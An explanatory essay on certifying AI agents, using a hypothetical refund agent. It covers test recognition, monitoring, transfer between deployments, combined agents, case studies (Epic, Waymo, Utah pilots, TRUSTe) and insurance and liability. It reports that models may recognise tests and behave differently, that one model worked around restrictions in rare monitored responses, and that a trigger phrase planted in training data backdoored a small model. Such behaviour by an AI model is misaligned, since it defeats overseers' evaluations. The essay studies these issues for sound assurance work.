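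Buying 400 items at an average of $60 costs $24,000, though the assessor can return most of the goods. The retailer also has to keep the false claims out of its customer records and sales figures. The agent could still recognize the test, for example if all the orders come from new accounts in the same city. Some tests are too dangerous to run live, such as giving a hospital's prescribing agent false information about a real patient.

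### Examining the model's internals

Examining a model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, and adjusting that activity may remove the effect of this recognition. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a particular kind of annotation in its code more often during tests than in real use. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did in use. They derived the adjustment from the model as it was before this training. This is encouraging because an assessor wouldn't know in advance what a model had learned to do differently.

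But the researchers had built one harmless habit into the model and knew what to look for. Heidari and colleagues also found that strong adjustments could damage a model's output so badly that one model returned empty responses. The largest obstacle for the retailer is access. Its vendor only rents the model, so the assessor would need the AI company's cooperation and specialists who can interpret what they find. It makes more sense to do this work once per model than once per shop.

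### Monitoring after release

Monitoring avoids the problem of staged tests because it covers what the agent does in use. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and reports in its September system card that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, usually to finish what a user had asked for. Monitoring also improves later tests. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

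Monitoring finds a failure only after the harm is done, and only if somebody can recognise it as a failure. A refund to a convincing liar looks the same as a refund to an honest customer. The retailer could directly estimate how many damage claims are false by asking for the goods back in a random 2% of claims and inspecting them, though this would cost some postage and annoy a few customers.

### Narrow and general agents

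The retailer's agent has a narrow job, but it may run on one of the most capable models available and so could still be good at recognising tests. The narrow job does limit what the agent can do when it recognises one. For example, a $200 limit in the refund tool's code applies whether or not the model suspects a test. False claims are also common and cheap enough for the assessor to stage hundreds of them in the live shop. For an agent like this, laboratory tests followed by unannounced live tests and inspections of returned goods should be enough to find a gap of a few percentage points between its behaviour under test and in use.

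An agent that runs a company's computer systems is much harder to certify. Its most serious failures might involve deleting backups or misusing an administrator's password. These are rare in ordinary use and too dangerous to stage in a live system, so the assessor has to simulate them. Anthropic lists this among the blind spots of its own audits, noting that flaws in a simulated computer can reveal to the model that it is being tested and change how it behaves. The assessor also can't check the simulation against real use, because there are hardly any real cases.

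A certificate for such an agent should therefore report how often the model recognised the tests and how much its behaviour changed when it did, but shouldn't present the test results as a failure rate for real use. The company would also have to rely more on measures that work whether or not the model recognises a test, such as keeping backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

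## Whether a pass carries over to a different deployment

The retailer's sister company sells phones for around $900 and wants to install the same agent. The vendor shows the company the retailer's certificate. Relying on that certificate would be transfer, which means using a result from one deployment as evidence about another.

Suppose the phone shop leaves the agent exactly as it is, including the $200 limit, and its staff decide on larger refunds. (A higher limit would change the agent itself, so the rules for changed agents would apply too.) A lot can still differ:

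| What differs | In the phone shop | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | Half of the conversations are refund disputes, compared with one in twenty at the retailer | More of the conversations in which the agent tends to make mistakes |
| Users and languages | Many customers write in Spanish | The assessor tested only English |
| Data | The order records list a phone and its charger as one item | The agent pays $150 for a missing $20 charger |
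| Connected systems | The payment system reports refunds a day late | The refund tool misses an earlier refund on the same order |
| Human oversight | Two employees do the work that eight do at the retailer | They approve large refunds with less care |
| Stakes | Customers return $900 phones, not $45 kettles | An honest customer loses far more if the agent wrongly refuses a return |
| Attackers | Phones are easy to resell | Organised fraudsters try harder |
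| Other agents | A second agent handles late deliveries | Both agents compensate the same customer |

None of this would show up in a digital fingerprint of the agent, because every file is the same as in the retailer's shop.

### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose the agent pays a wrong refund in 0.01% of conversations about orders and in 0.2% of refund disputes. If disputes make up a share *w* of all conversations, then

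overall failure rate = (1 − *w*) × 0.01% + *w* × 0.2%

The overall rate is 0.0195% at the retailer, where *w* is 5%, and 0.105% at the phone shop, where *w* is 50%. In 100,000 conversations a month, that is about 20 wrong refunds at the retailer and 105 at the phone shop, although the agent handles each kind of conversation equally well in both places.

The retailer's 5,000 clean tests supported an upper bound of 0.06%. The phone shop's rate is above that bound, as would be the rate at any shop where disputes make up more than about 26% of conversations. The certificate was correct only for the retailer's mix of conversations.

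In practice nobody knows the two rates exactly, which makes the phone shop's position worse. If the assessor copied the retailer's mix, only 250 of the 5,000 tests were disputes. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate as high as 1.2% on disputes. In a shop where half the conversations are disputes, the overall failure rate could be 0.6%, ten times the certified bound.

An assessor who expects other shops to use the certificate can test more disputes. The table shows the highest overall failure rate that 5,000 clean tests leave open at 95% confidence:

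| Tests | Shop with 5% disputes | Shop with 50% disputes | Shop with only disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,750 order queries and 250 disputes | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 2,500 of each | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The even split gives every shop a bound of 0.12% or better, but the retailer's own bound nearly doubles. A retailer that pays for all the tests itself would prefer the first row. A vendor with 500 client shops should prefer the second and publish the results for each type of task so that each shop can apply its own mix of tasks.

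### A task nobody tested

The phone shop also lets customers trade in old phones for store credit. Suppose trade-ins make up 10% of its conversations, with order queries and disputes at 45% each. If the agent handles a share *q* of trade-ins wrongly,

overall failure rate = 45% × 0.01% + 45% × 0.2% + 10% × *q* = 0.0945% + 10% × *q*

The retailer doesn't accept trade-ins, so its tests contain no information about *q*. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.0945% to about 10.1%. Changing the weights can't narrow this range, because the weight for trade-ins multiplies *q*, which nobody has measured.

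A small local test of trade-ins is better than an expert's guess. An expert might use 0.2% on the assumption that trade-ins resemble disputes, but a trade-in requires the agent to judge the condition of a used phone, which it never had to do with kettles. If the agent handles 300 trial trade-ins without a mistake, *q* is probably below 1%, and trade-ins then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. This could take much less work than testing everything again.

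### The conditions for transfer

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a general theory of such problems, which they call transportability. It uses assumptions about what causes what to work out when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. In the simplest case, the answer is the calculation above:

rate in the new setting = sum over task types of (rate in the old setting × share in the new setting)

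This works only if the assessor tested every type of task that occurs in the new shop, but the new shop handles trade-ins, which the assessor did not test. The failure rate for each type of task must also be the same in both shops.

The second condition is harder to check. "Refund dispute" may mean a cracked lid at the retailer and a phone that won't switch on at the sister company. The agent can see a crack in a photo, but a phone that won't switch on looks like any phone with its screen off. The 0.2% would then be the wrong rate to reweight. Splitting disputes into visible and invisible faults might fix this, but each category would contain fewer tests, so its bound would be looser.

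It also matters which differences the assessor adjusts for. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. If a treatment works differently at different ages and New Yorkers are older, the researchers should reweight the results by age. But suppose the data record language skill, which is correlated with age, instead of age itself. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how early people acquire the skill, the Los Angeles results already apply to New York, and reweighting them by language skill would introduce an error.

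The length of customers' messages could mislead an assessor in the same way. At the retailer, long messages might be associated with failures only because people write more when they are in a dispute. If the phone shop's customers write long messages because its chat window is larger, the assessor shouldn't adjust for length. The retailer's statistics alone can't show whether to adjust, so someone has to know why the messages are long.

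Even a correct estimate of the failure rate in a new deployment is not enough to carry a pass over if each failure costs more there. With an average wrong refund of $60, the retailer loses about $1,170 a month on its 19.5 mistakes. If the phone shop's 105 mistakes average $150, it loses $15,750 a month. Its failure rate is about five times the retailer's, but its loss is more than thirteen times as large. The EU's rules for high-risk AI tie an assessment to the system's intended purpose, so they might miss this difference, since both shops use the agent for refunds.

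### Certificates that state where they stop

Certificates could be made non-transferable. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes that each certificate be valid only for the named agent, and that any change to its code, model version or ontology (the formal description of the business's concepts and rules) invalidate it. The phone shop would probably need its own ontology, and so its own certificate. But a second kettle shop could use the same code, model version and ontology with far more dishonest customers, and this check would not detect the difference.

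*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) instead proposes authorising each deployment of a high-risk system separately. The certificate would identify the deployment and its scope, and the outcome could be approval, approval with conditions that a computer can check, or denial. For the phone shop, one condition might be that staff can veto any trade-in. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on agents that act through a customer's own account, likewise argues for certifying specific tasks.

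Reusing earlier results could make separate approval for each shop less expensive. An assessor could accept the retailer's results for order queries, test how the agent handles disputes and trade-ins at the phone shop, and check the shop's payment system.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes a certificate with software that keeps checking whether the certificate still applies. The software compares current conditions with the certified ones and reports whether the system is inside, at the boundary of or outside its "competence envelope". It also prescribes an action, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. In the phone shop, the first message about a trade-in might change the status to "outside" and send the conversation to staff.

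Shakhovska and colleagues tested the idea mainly on systems that classify data, not on agents. One system, trained on posts from January 2026, predicted whether posts from Telegram channels about a war would be widely forwarded. Its error rate rose from 13% that month to 35% over the following months as the news changed. A monitor with access to the new posts but not the right answers tracked this rise moderately well (rank correlation 0.60). When the system answered only the 70% of cases that the monitor rated safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. That is a real improvement, but a retailer would still have many errors and need staff to handle the other 30% of cases.

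They also prove that good test results in one setting can't rule out failure in another. Suppose two agents behave identically unless a message contains a trade-in code, in which case the second agent pays whatever the customer asks. No kettle customer has such a code, so the two agents would get the same results at the retailer however many trials the assessor ran, but only the first would be safe in the phone shop. The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show that they are common.

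The assessor could tell the two agents apart before the move only by looking inside the model or testing with trade-in codes. Looking inside may not be enough. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model on data containing a planted trigger phrase. When the phrase was in 20% of one class of training messages, adding it to new messages fooled the model 99% of the time, compared with 39% without any planting. The planting barely changed the results of ordinary tests on clean messages, or of an audit of which words influenced the model's decisions on those messages.

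### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals learned some of this from a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built the system into its product, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. It was a prediction model rather than an agent, since it raised alerts and left treatment to staff.

Epic told hospitals that its sepsis model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC here measures how well the model separates patients with sepsis from other patients, and guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

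At the alert level examined, the model identified only 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

The gap between 0.83 and 0.63 reflects more than the change of deployment, because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. A model can also look better if the test counts predictions of sepsis that doctors have already begun to treat. This is a separate risk for anyone relying on a certificate from another deployment, because the first assessor may have defined "success" differently.

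The mix of patients matters too. In the Michigan figures, the model catches 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 17% of other patients. If both rates stayed the same at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis instead of 7%, only about 4% of the model's alerts would be correct, and staff might soon ignore them.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions but overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The retailer's vendor could similarly test the agent on each new shop's past conversations before letting it handle refunds there.

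### Agents in new industries and cities

Direct measurements of one finished agent in two businesses are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from tests that give the same model different tools and rules. One of these, τ²-bench, has simulated customers contact an agent about shop orders, flights or phone service. Anthropic published these success rates when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025:

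| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86.8% | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 49.6% |

The three models scored nearly the same in retail, but in telecom the best succeeded about twice as often as the worst. A buyer who saw only the retail column would miss this difference. The gap may be wider in telecom partly because telecom customers in this test have to change settings on their own phones, so the agent must guide them as well as use its tools.

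The table can't show how much worse an unchanged agent would do in another industry, because the instructions and tools changed with the industry and some of the tasks may be harder. The models are also old. But the results are evidence against assuming that an agent that does well in one kind of customer service will do about as well in another.

The surrounding software matters too, as the benchmark data from Hardy and colleagues showed. The certificate is therefore weaker evidence for a phone shop that connects the certified model to its own chat software than for one that installs the vendor's complete agent.

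Driverless cars provide better evidence on moving a finished system, since the same company's cars operate in several cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage varied by city. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

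Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers was about 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix (0.65 against 0.24). This could be because the cars crash more often in San Francisco or because human drivers there crash less often, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. The cars still did better than human drivers in all three cities, so the direction of the result carried over, though its size did not.

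### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Regulators can also limit a permission to the settings where they trust a system. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by adding a restriction to the company's existing permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

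Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, describes the incidents that led Waymo to pause driverless freeway rides in all its markets. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Freeway rides had always been more limited than street rides. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company allowed them in only five of its 13 operating areas.

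Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. Freeways probably account for a small part of those miles, because Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025. A high failure rate on freeways could therefore have little effect on the overall figure, just as a high failure rate on disputes has little effect on the retailer's 0.0195%.

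The injury statistics also leave out some failures. Waymo says the recent incidents in which its cars drove into closed construction zones caused no collisions or injuries. If that's right, such incidents don't change the injury statistics, however often they happen, so a regulator that cares about construction crews has to count them separately.

City streets also have roadworks and police cars, so the department could have treated the incidents as evidence against street driving. It presumably considered the same mistake more dangerous at freeway speeds. The car may misjudge a closure equally often on both kinds of road, so the relevant condition is again that mistakes be comparably harmful in both deployments.

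After similar incidents in May, Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the department says its cars kept entering construction zones. That history matters in deciding when to lift the restriction. Sataua reports that Waymo now has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More incident-free miles on city streets would provide little evidence of that.

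### Utah's pilots for AI prescriptions

Utah combines narrow limits with supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them:

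1. For 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot is open only to adults in Utah and doesn't cover severe acne or oral drugs. The system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. This limit should carry over to any clinic that installs the same software, but whether the system chooses the right treatment may depend on the patients.

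Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the reviewing physicians should expect about four disagreements in the first 100 patients. Most of these may be harmless differences of opinion. But a dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 patients would probably not appear in the first two stages, so it would have to be caught in the weekly samples.

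The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for 12 months "solely as outlined in the Proposal" and states that it is neither an endorsement nor an approval of the technology. A clinic in another state therefore couldn't cite the agreement as a certificate, but it could learn from the results if Utah publishes them by type of patient and treatment.

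Utah made a separate agreement, with its own tests, when the company Legion wanted its AI system to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The state had already allowed a system from another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians check the first 250 requests handled by Legion's system before the prescriptions go out, and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They check the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%. The system must also pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

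These thresholds are less strict than they look. Legion's system can pass the first stage with four disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could then still be about 3.6% at 95% confidence. With nine disagreements in the second stage, the true rate could still be about 1.6%.

Published descriptions of Doctronic's pilot differ on how the first 250 cases are counted, which matters a great deal for whether a pass carries over to another deployment. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says a physician checks the first 250 renewals of each drug class before the system may act alone. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* refers to the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose cases physicians review afterwards. A separate count for each class would give the state evidence on every type of drug. If the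 count covers all patients together, a class that makes up 1% of renewals would appear only two or three times in the first 250, and a clinic that mostly prescribed drugs of that class could learn almost nothing from the result.

### Two certified agents and one order

Two agents can together exceed a limit that each one obeys. Suppose the retailer adds a second certified agent, for late deliveries, alongside its certified returns agent. Each may refund up to $200 per order, and its own refund tool enforces that limit in code. A customer's $400 set of pans arrives late and scratched. The returns agent refunds $200 for the scratches, and the delivery agent refunds $200 for the delay. The retailer has now refunded $400 on one order, though both certificates are still true because each agent stayed within its own limit.

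With *n* such agents, a customer could get at most *n* × $200, up to the price of the order. The retailer could lower each agent's limit to $100, but then neither could settle an ordinary $150 claim. The payment system is the better place to set one limit for the whole order, as it is for repeated refunds by a single agent.

Even this shared limit can fail if the payment system looks up earlier refunds first and records the new one a second later. Two agents that request a refund at the same moment may both find that the customer has received nothing, and both payments then go through. To prevent this, the payment system has to check and record each refund in a single step. An assessor who tests one agent at a time will never see this fault, so the tests should include simultaneous requests.

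Failure rates seem easier to combine. Suppose one agent summarises a claim and another decides whether to pay it. Each passed 5,000 tests without a failure, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.06%. We can then be at least 90% confident that the chance of at least one agent failing is at most 0.12%, whether or not their failures are related.

The assessor tested the deciding agent on customers' own words, but it now reads another agent's summaries. A summary might leave out that the customer gave two different dates for the damage. That omission would be minor by the summarizing agent's standards, but it would remove the deciding agent's best reason to refuse. Connecting the two agents has put the deciding agent in a new deployment, even though it is still in the same shop, and its 0.06% may no longer hold.

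### What a certificate for a combination must assume

A compositional certificate would let an assessor certify a system's parts separately and calculate a result for the whole. For AI systems that write code in several steps, *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) works out the mathematics of how much the final outcome can change if someone replaces a component or rewords an instruction.

Each step has a defect, which is the most that its results can differ between two inputs that the certificate treats as equivalent. With an initial difference of ε and steps with defects η₁ to η*ₙ*,

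change in the probability of any covered outcome ≤ ε + η₁ + … + η*ₙ*

Suppose the retailer replaces the summarising agent. If the initial difference is 0.5 percentage points and three later steps have defects of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 points, the share of false claims the system pays can rise by at most the sum of these, 2.5 points. If the old system paid 3% of false claims, the new one pays no more than 5.5%. The calculation doesn't show that the old 3% was acceptable.

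The two certificates must use the same categories where the agents interact. If the first agent sorts claims into "damaged" and "late", but the second agent's certificate distinguishes damage in transit from damage by the customer, the assessor can't combine the certificates. Memory and earlier conversations must count as part of each agent's input, since two claims that look equivalent may lead to different results if the agent has notes on one of the customers. The assessor must also know the order in which the agents act, or prove that the result holds for every possible order of events.

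The certificate also has to record the outcome that matters. Priami illustrates this with two programs that sort a list of numbers, one by returning a sorted copy and the other by rearranging the original list. They seem equivalent to an observer who checks only the returned numbers, but the difference matters to a user who needs the list in its original order. Similarly, certificates that record only what each agent pays can't support a limit on the total the customer receives.

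Meeting these requirements by testing could be expensive. Suppose the retailer wants to compare 100 pairs of supposedly equivalent requests, with two possible results (pay or refuse), and to measure every difference to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Priami's formula requires about 7,700 runs of each request, or 1.5 million in all. That would cost about $310,000 at the invented price of $0.20 per run used earlier. The formula is conservative, so a sharper method might need fewer runs, but this total covers only one step.

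The evidence for the method so far consists of proofs and small checks, including one of six sorting programs on 121 lists. Priami didn't test a language model and doesn't claim that real models treat equivalent requests alike.

Someone must also be able to enforce the assumptions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much common control there is over the agents. The retailer governs both of its own agents, so it can impose one refund limit in the payment system. If the courier's agent also compensates customers for late parcels, the two companies need an agreement and a shared record of payments. A shopper's own agent may be under no common rules, and the retailer may not know that it is dealing with an agent.

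Reid and colleagues warn that controls sufficient within one organisation do not carry over to the other two situations. The retailer's assessor can't assume that the shopper's agent uses a particular model, makes a fixed number of requests or describes damage honestly. The assessor can only test the retailer's side against many kinds of agent, including several that make claims on the same order at once.

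## How far buyers, courts and regulators can rely on a certificate

The retailer will often see a vendor's certificate before any test results, for instance when it compares a dozen vendors' websites. How much the certificate should improve the retailer's opinion of a vendor depends on how strict the certifier is and which vendors apply.

Suppose 60% of the refund agents on the market meet the criteria, and the certifier passes 95% of the good agents and 30% of the bad ones. If the vendors of 1,000 such agents all apply, 570 of the 600 good agents pass, and so do 120 of the 400 bad ones. The chance that a certified agent is good is then

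570 / (570 + 120) ≈ 83%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If *g* is the share of applicants that are good,

P(good | certified) = *g* × P(pass | good) / [*g* × P(pass | good) + (1 − *g*) × P(pass | bad)]

Weak vendors may apply more often than strong ones, because a vendor with a famous name can sell its agent without a certificate. Economists call this adverse selection. If only 30% of applicants are good, the chance that a certified agent is good falls to 285/(285 + 210), or about 58%. The retailer would do no better than by picking an agent at random from the whole market, where 60% are good.

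Selection can also favour good applicants, as it did in workplace safety. The table shows the chance that a certified agent is good for different applicants and certifiers, all of which pass 95% of good agents:

| Share of bad agents that the certifier passes | 30% of applicants are good | 60% are good | 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 58% | 83% | 93% |
| 80% | 34% | 64% | 83% |

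A certificate can be reliable even when many applicants are bad, provided the certifier passes few of the bad ones. The retailer can't directly see what share of bad agents pass, but it can ask the certifier how many applicants it has refused and how many certificates it has withdrawn.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Adverse selection has happened with a real certificate. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) showed that a seal should raise a rational visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones, and tested whether TRUSTe's seal met this condition.

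His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' lists of members:

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
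|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when the comparison was limited to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

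Edelman attributes BBBOnLine's better result to its closer checks on applicants, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. This is plausible, but three bad sites are too few to establish it. When he compared only sites with downloads or forms, BBBOnLine's members looked slightly worse than other sites, though chance could explain that too. Closer checks also took time, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

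The share of TRUSTe's member sites that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman's figures assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour before they were measured. One explanation for the rise is that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could profit from until visitors noticed. Today's well-known holders of AIUC-1 certificates could likewise give the certificate a good name that less reputable applicants later profit from.

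TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not whether it refused the right sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured different things from those covered by TRUSTe's criteria. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that visitors cared about such behaviour even if the rules allowed it. To that extent, the seal suffered from means-ends decoupling, because a site could follow the rules without serving their purpose. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were still trustworthy, so a visitor had little reason to avoid a site because of its seal.

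In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while its website said that every holder was recertified each year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order of March 2015 forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, according to the FTC. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the order does not specify what should happen to the companies that held the seals.

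The FTC's case against TRUSTe concerned the company's promises, not whether the sites it certified were safe. The case is a good reason to ask for proof that AIUC-1's quarterly retests took place.

### Whether insurance keeps a certifier honest

TRUSTe earned a fee from a website only if it certified that site. AIUC has a similar conflict of interest, and others. Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC also accredits the auditors. Zack Korman, whose criticism Zeltser reports, argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

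AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a serious argument, and TRUSTe had no comparable incentive. But the argument holds only if AIUC pays a large enough share of the claims.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $40,000 in fees and commission by certifying a bad agent, and that the agent adds $200,000 to expected insurance claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses $160,000. It breaks even if it pays 20% of them, and gains $20,000 if it pays 10%.

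AIUC probably doesn't pay all the claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that traditional insurers back the policy for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. Armilla, another seller of AI insurance, is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Chaucer, an underwriter at Lloyd's of London, backs one of Armilla's policies. In such arrangements the insurer normally pays most or all of the claims. AIUC doesn't seem to have published what share it pays.

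The insurers behind AIUC have a reason to want strict tests. They could stop backing its policies if claims were high, which would put indirect pressure on AIUC. But they may need years of claims to notice that the tests are too easy, and a certified agent whose vendor buys no insurance would never generate a claim.

The incentive also applies only to harms that the policies cover. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (facts that the model invents). According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's insurance could cover incidents such as a sales agent exposing customers' personal information or a finance assistant misquoting tax information. The full terms of the ElevenLabs policy, including its limits and exclusions, don't seem to be public.

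The retailer's main worry may well fall outside such a policy. An agent that refunds a customer who lied about a broken kettle has neither invented a fact nor leaked data. Even if the policy covered unjustified refunds, each loss would be small, and a policy that paid only for annual losses above $50,000 would pay nothing towards the $36,000 a year of wrong payments in the earlier example. If the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer $45, the customer will probably complain or give up, and no insurer will hear of it.

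Insurance may also not fully cover very large losses. If a model update makes hundreds of vendors' agents fail on the same day, the claims could exceed what the insurers agreed to pay. Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers cap AI-related payouts below a policy's overall limit. Others have filed AI exclusions with regulators, which lets them withdraw cover at a later renewal, though several say they have no current plans to use the exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policy measures to strengthen the market.

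Insurance therefore gives AIUC, or its insurers, a reason to prevent losses that are large enough to claim for and small enough to fall within the policy limit. For other harms, the retailer has to rely on the quality of the tests.

### What a certificate does in law

Suppose the agent tells a customer that her kettle is safe to use despite its cracked lid, and boiling water scalds her. Whether the vendor's certificate matters in court depends on the legal effect that the law gives it:

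| Legal effect | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | The holder can show the certificate to a court, but no law says how much it counts | Most private certificates |
| Relevant evidence | A law says that the court should consider it along with everything else | California's new law on AI verification |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators assume that the product meets the rules the certificate covers, unless someone shows otherwise | Some cybersecurity certificates under the EU AI Act |
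| Condition of sale | The seller can't lawfully sell without it | US radio transmitters that need certification |
| Defence or reduced liability | The holder is harder to sue successfully | A bill in Ohio |

A presumption of conformity helps the vendor with regulators but doesn't by itself determine whether the customer gets compensation. Making a certificate a condition of sale generally doesn't determine that either. PIP's implants had the required certificates, and women who received them still had claims against the manufacturer.

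The strongest protection in the table is the one in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*. It would let the state's attorney general license "independent verification organizations" to check AI models and applications for particular risks. If someone then sued over a personal injury or damage to property, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable, provided that three conditions held:

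1. A licensed organisation had verified the model or application, and the verification was in force at the time of the injury.
2. The injury arose from a risk that the organisation had a licence to verify and did verify.
3. The product belonged to the market segment that the licence covered, if the licence named one.

If the verifier had checked the agent only for data leaks, the scalded customer's claim would proceed as usual. If it had checked for dangerous product advice, she would have to prove that the defendant did something on a list and that this caused her injury. She would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and failing to make a correction the verifier ordered. It doesn't include ordinary carelessness, so an honest but careless vendor would probably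 win.

The list also covers only the defendant's own conduct. If the vendor misled the verifier but the customer sued the retailer, the presumption might still protect the retailer. The bill contains no rule on whether the customer could sue the verifier instead.

Such a law may attract the weak applicants who reduce a certificate's value, because protection from lawsuits is worth most to the vendors who expect the most lawsuits. The bill has some safeguards against this. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry and keep monitoring the products they verify, and developers must tell them about material changes.

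The bill also requires the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a verified product causes a material harm of the type the verifier was meant to prevent. The attorney general may first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem, if the public interest requires it. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to be strict, perhaps too strong, because no test can rule out one injury in millions of conversations, so even a careful verifier could lose its licence.

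Edelman would place more of the risk on certifiers. He suggests that a certifier could be liable if it fails to take reasonable care, much as people have tried to sue auditors and rating agencies, with mixed results. TRUSTe's terms, however, forbade users to rely on its certifications. The conflicting PIP judgments also show how uncertain it is that a claim against a certifier would succeed.

### The state of US legislation

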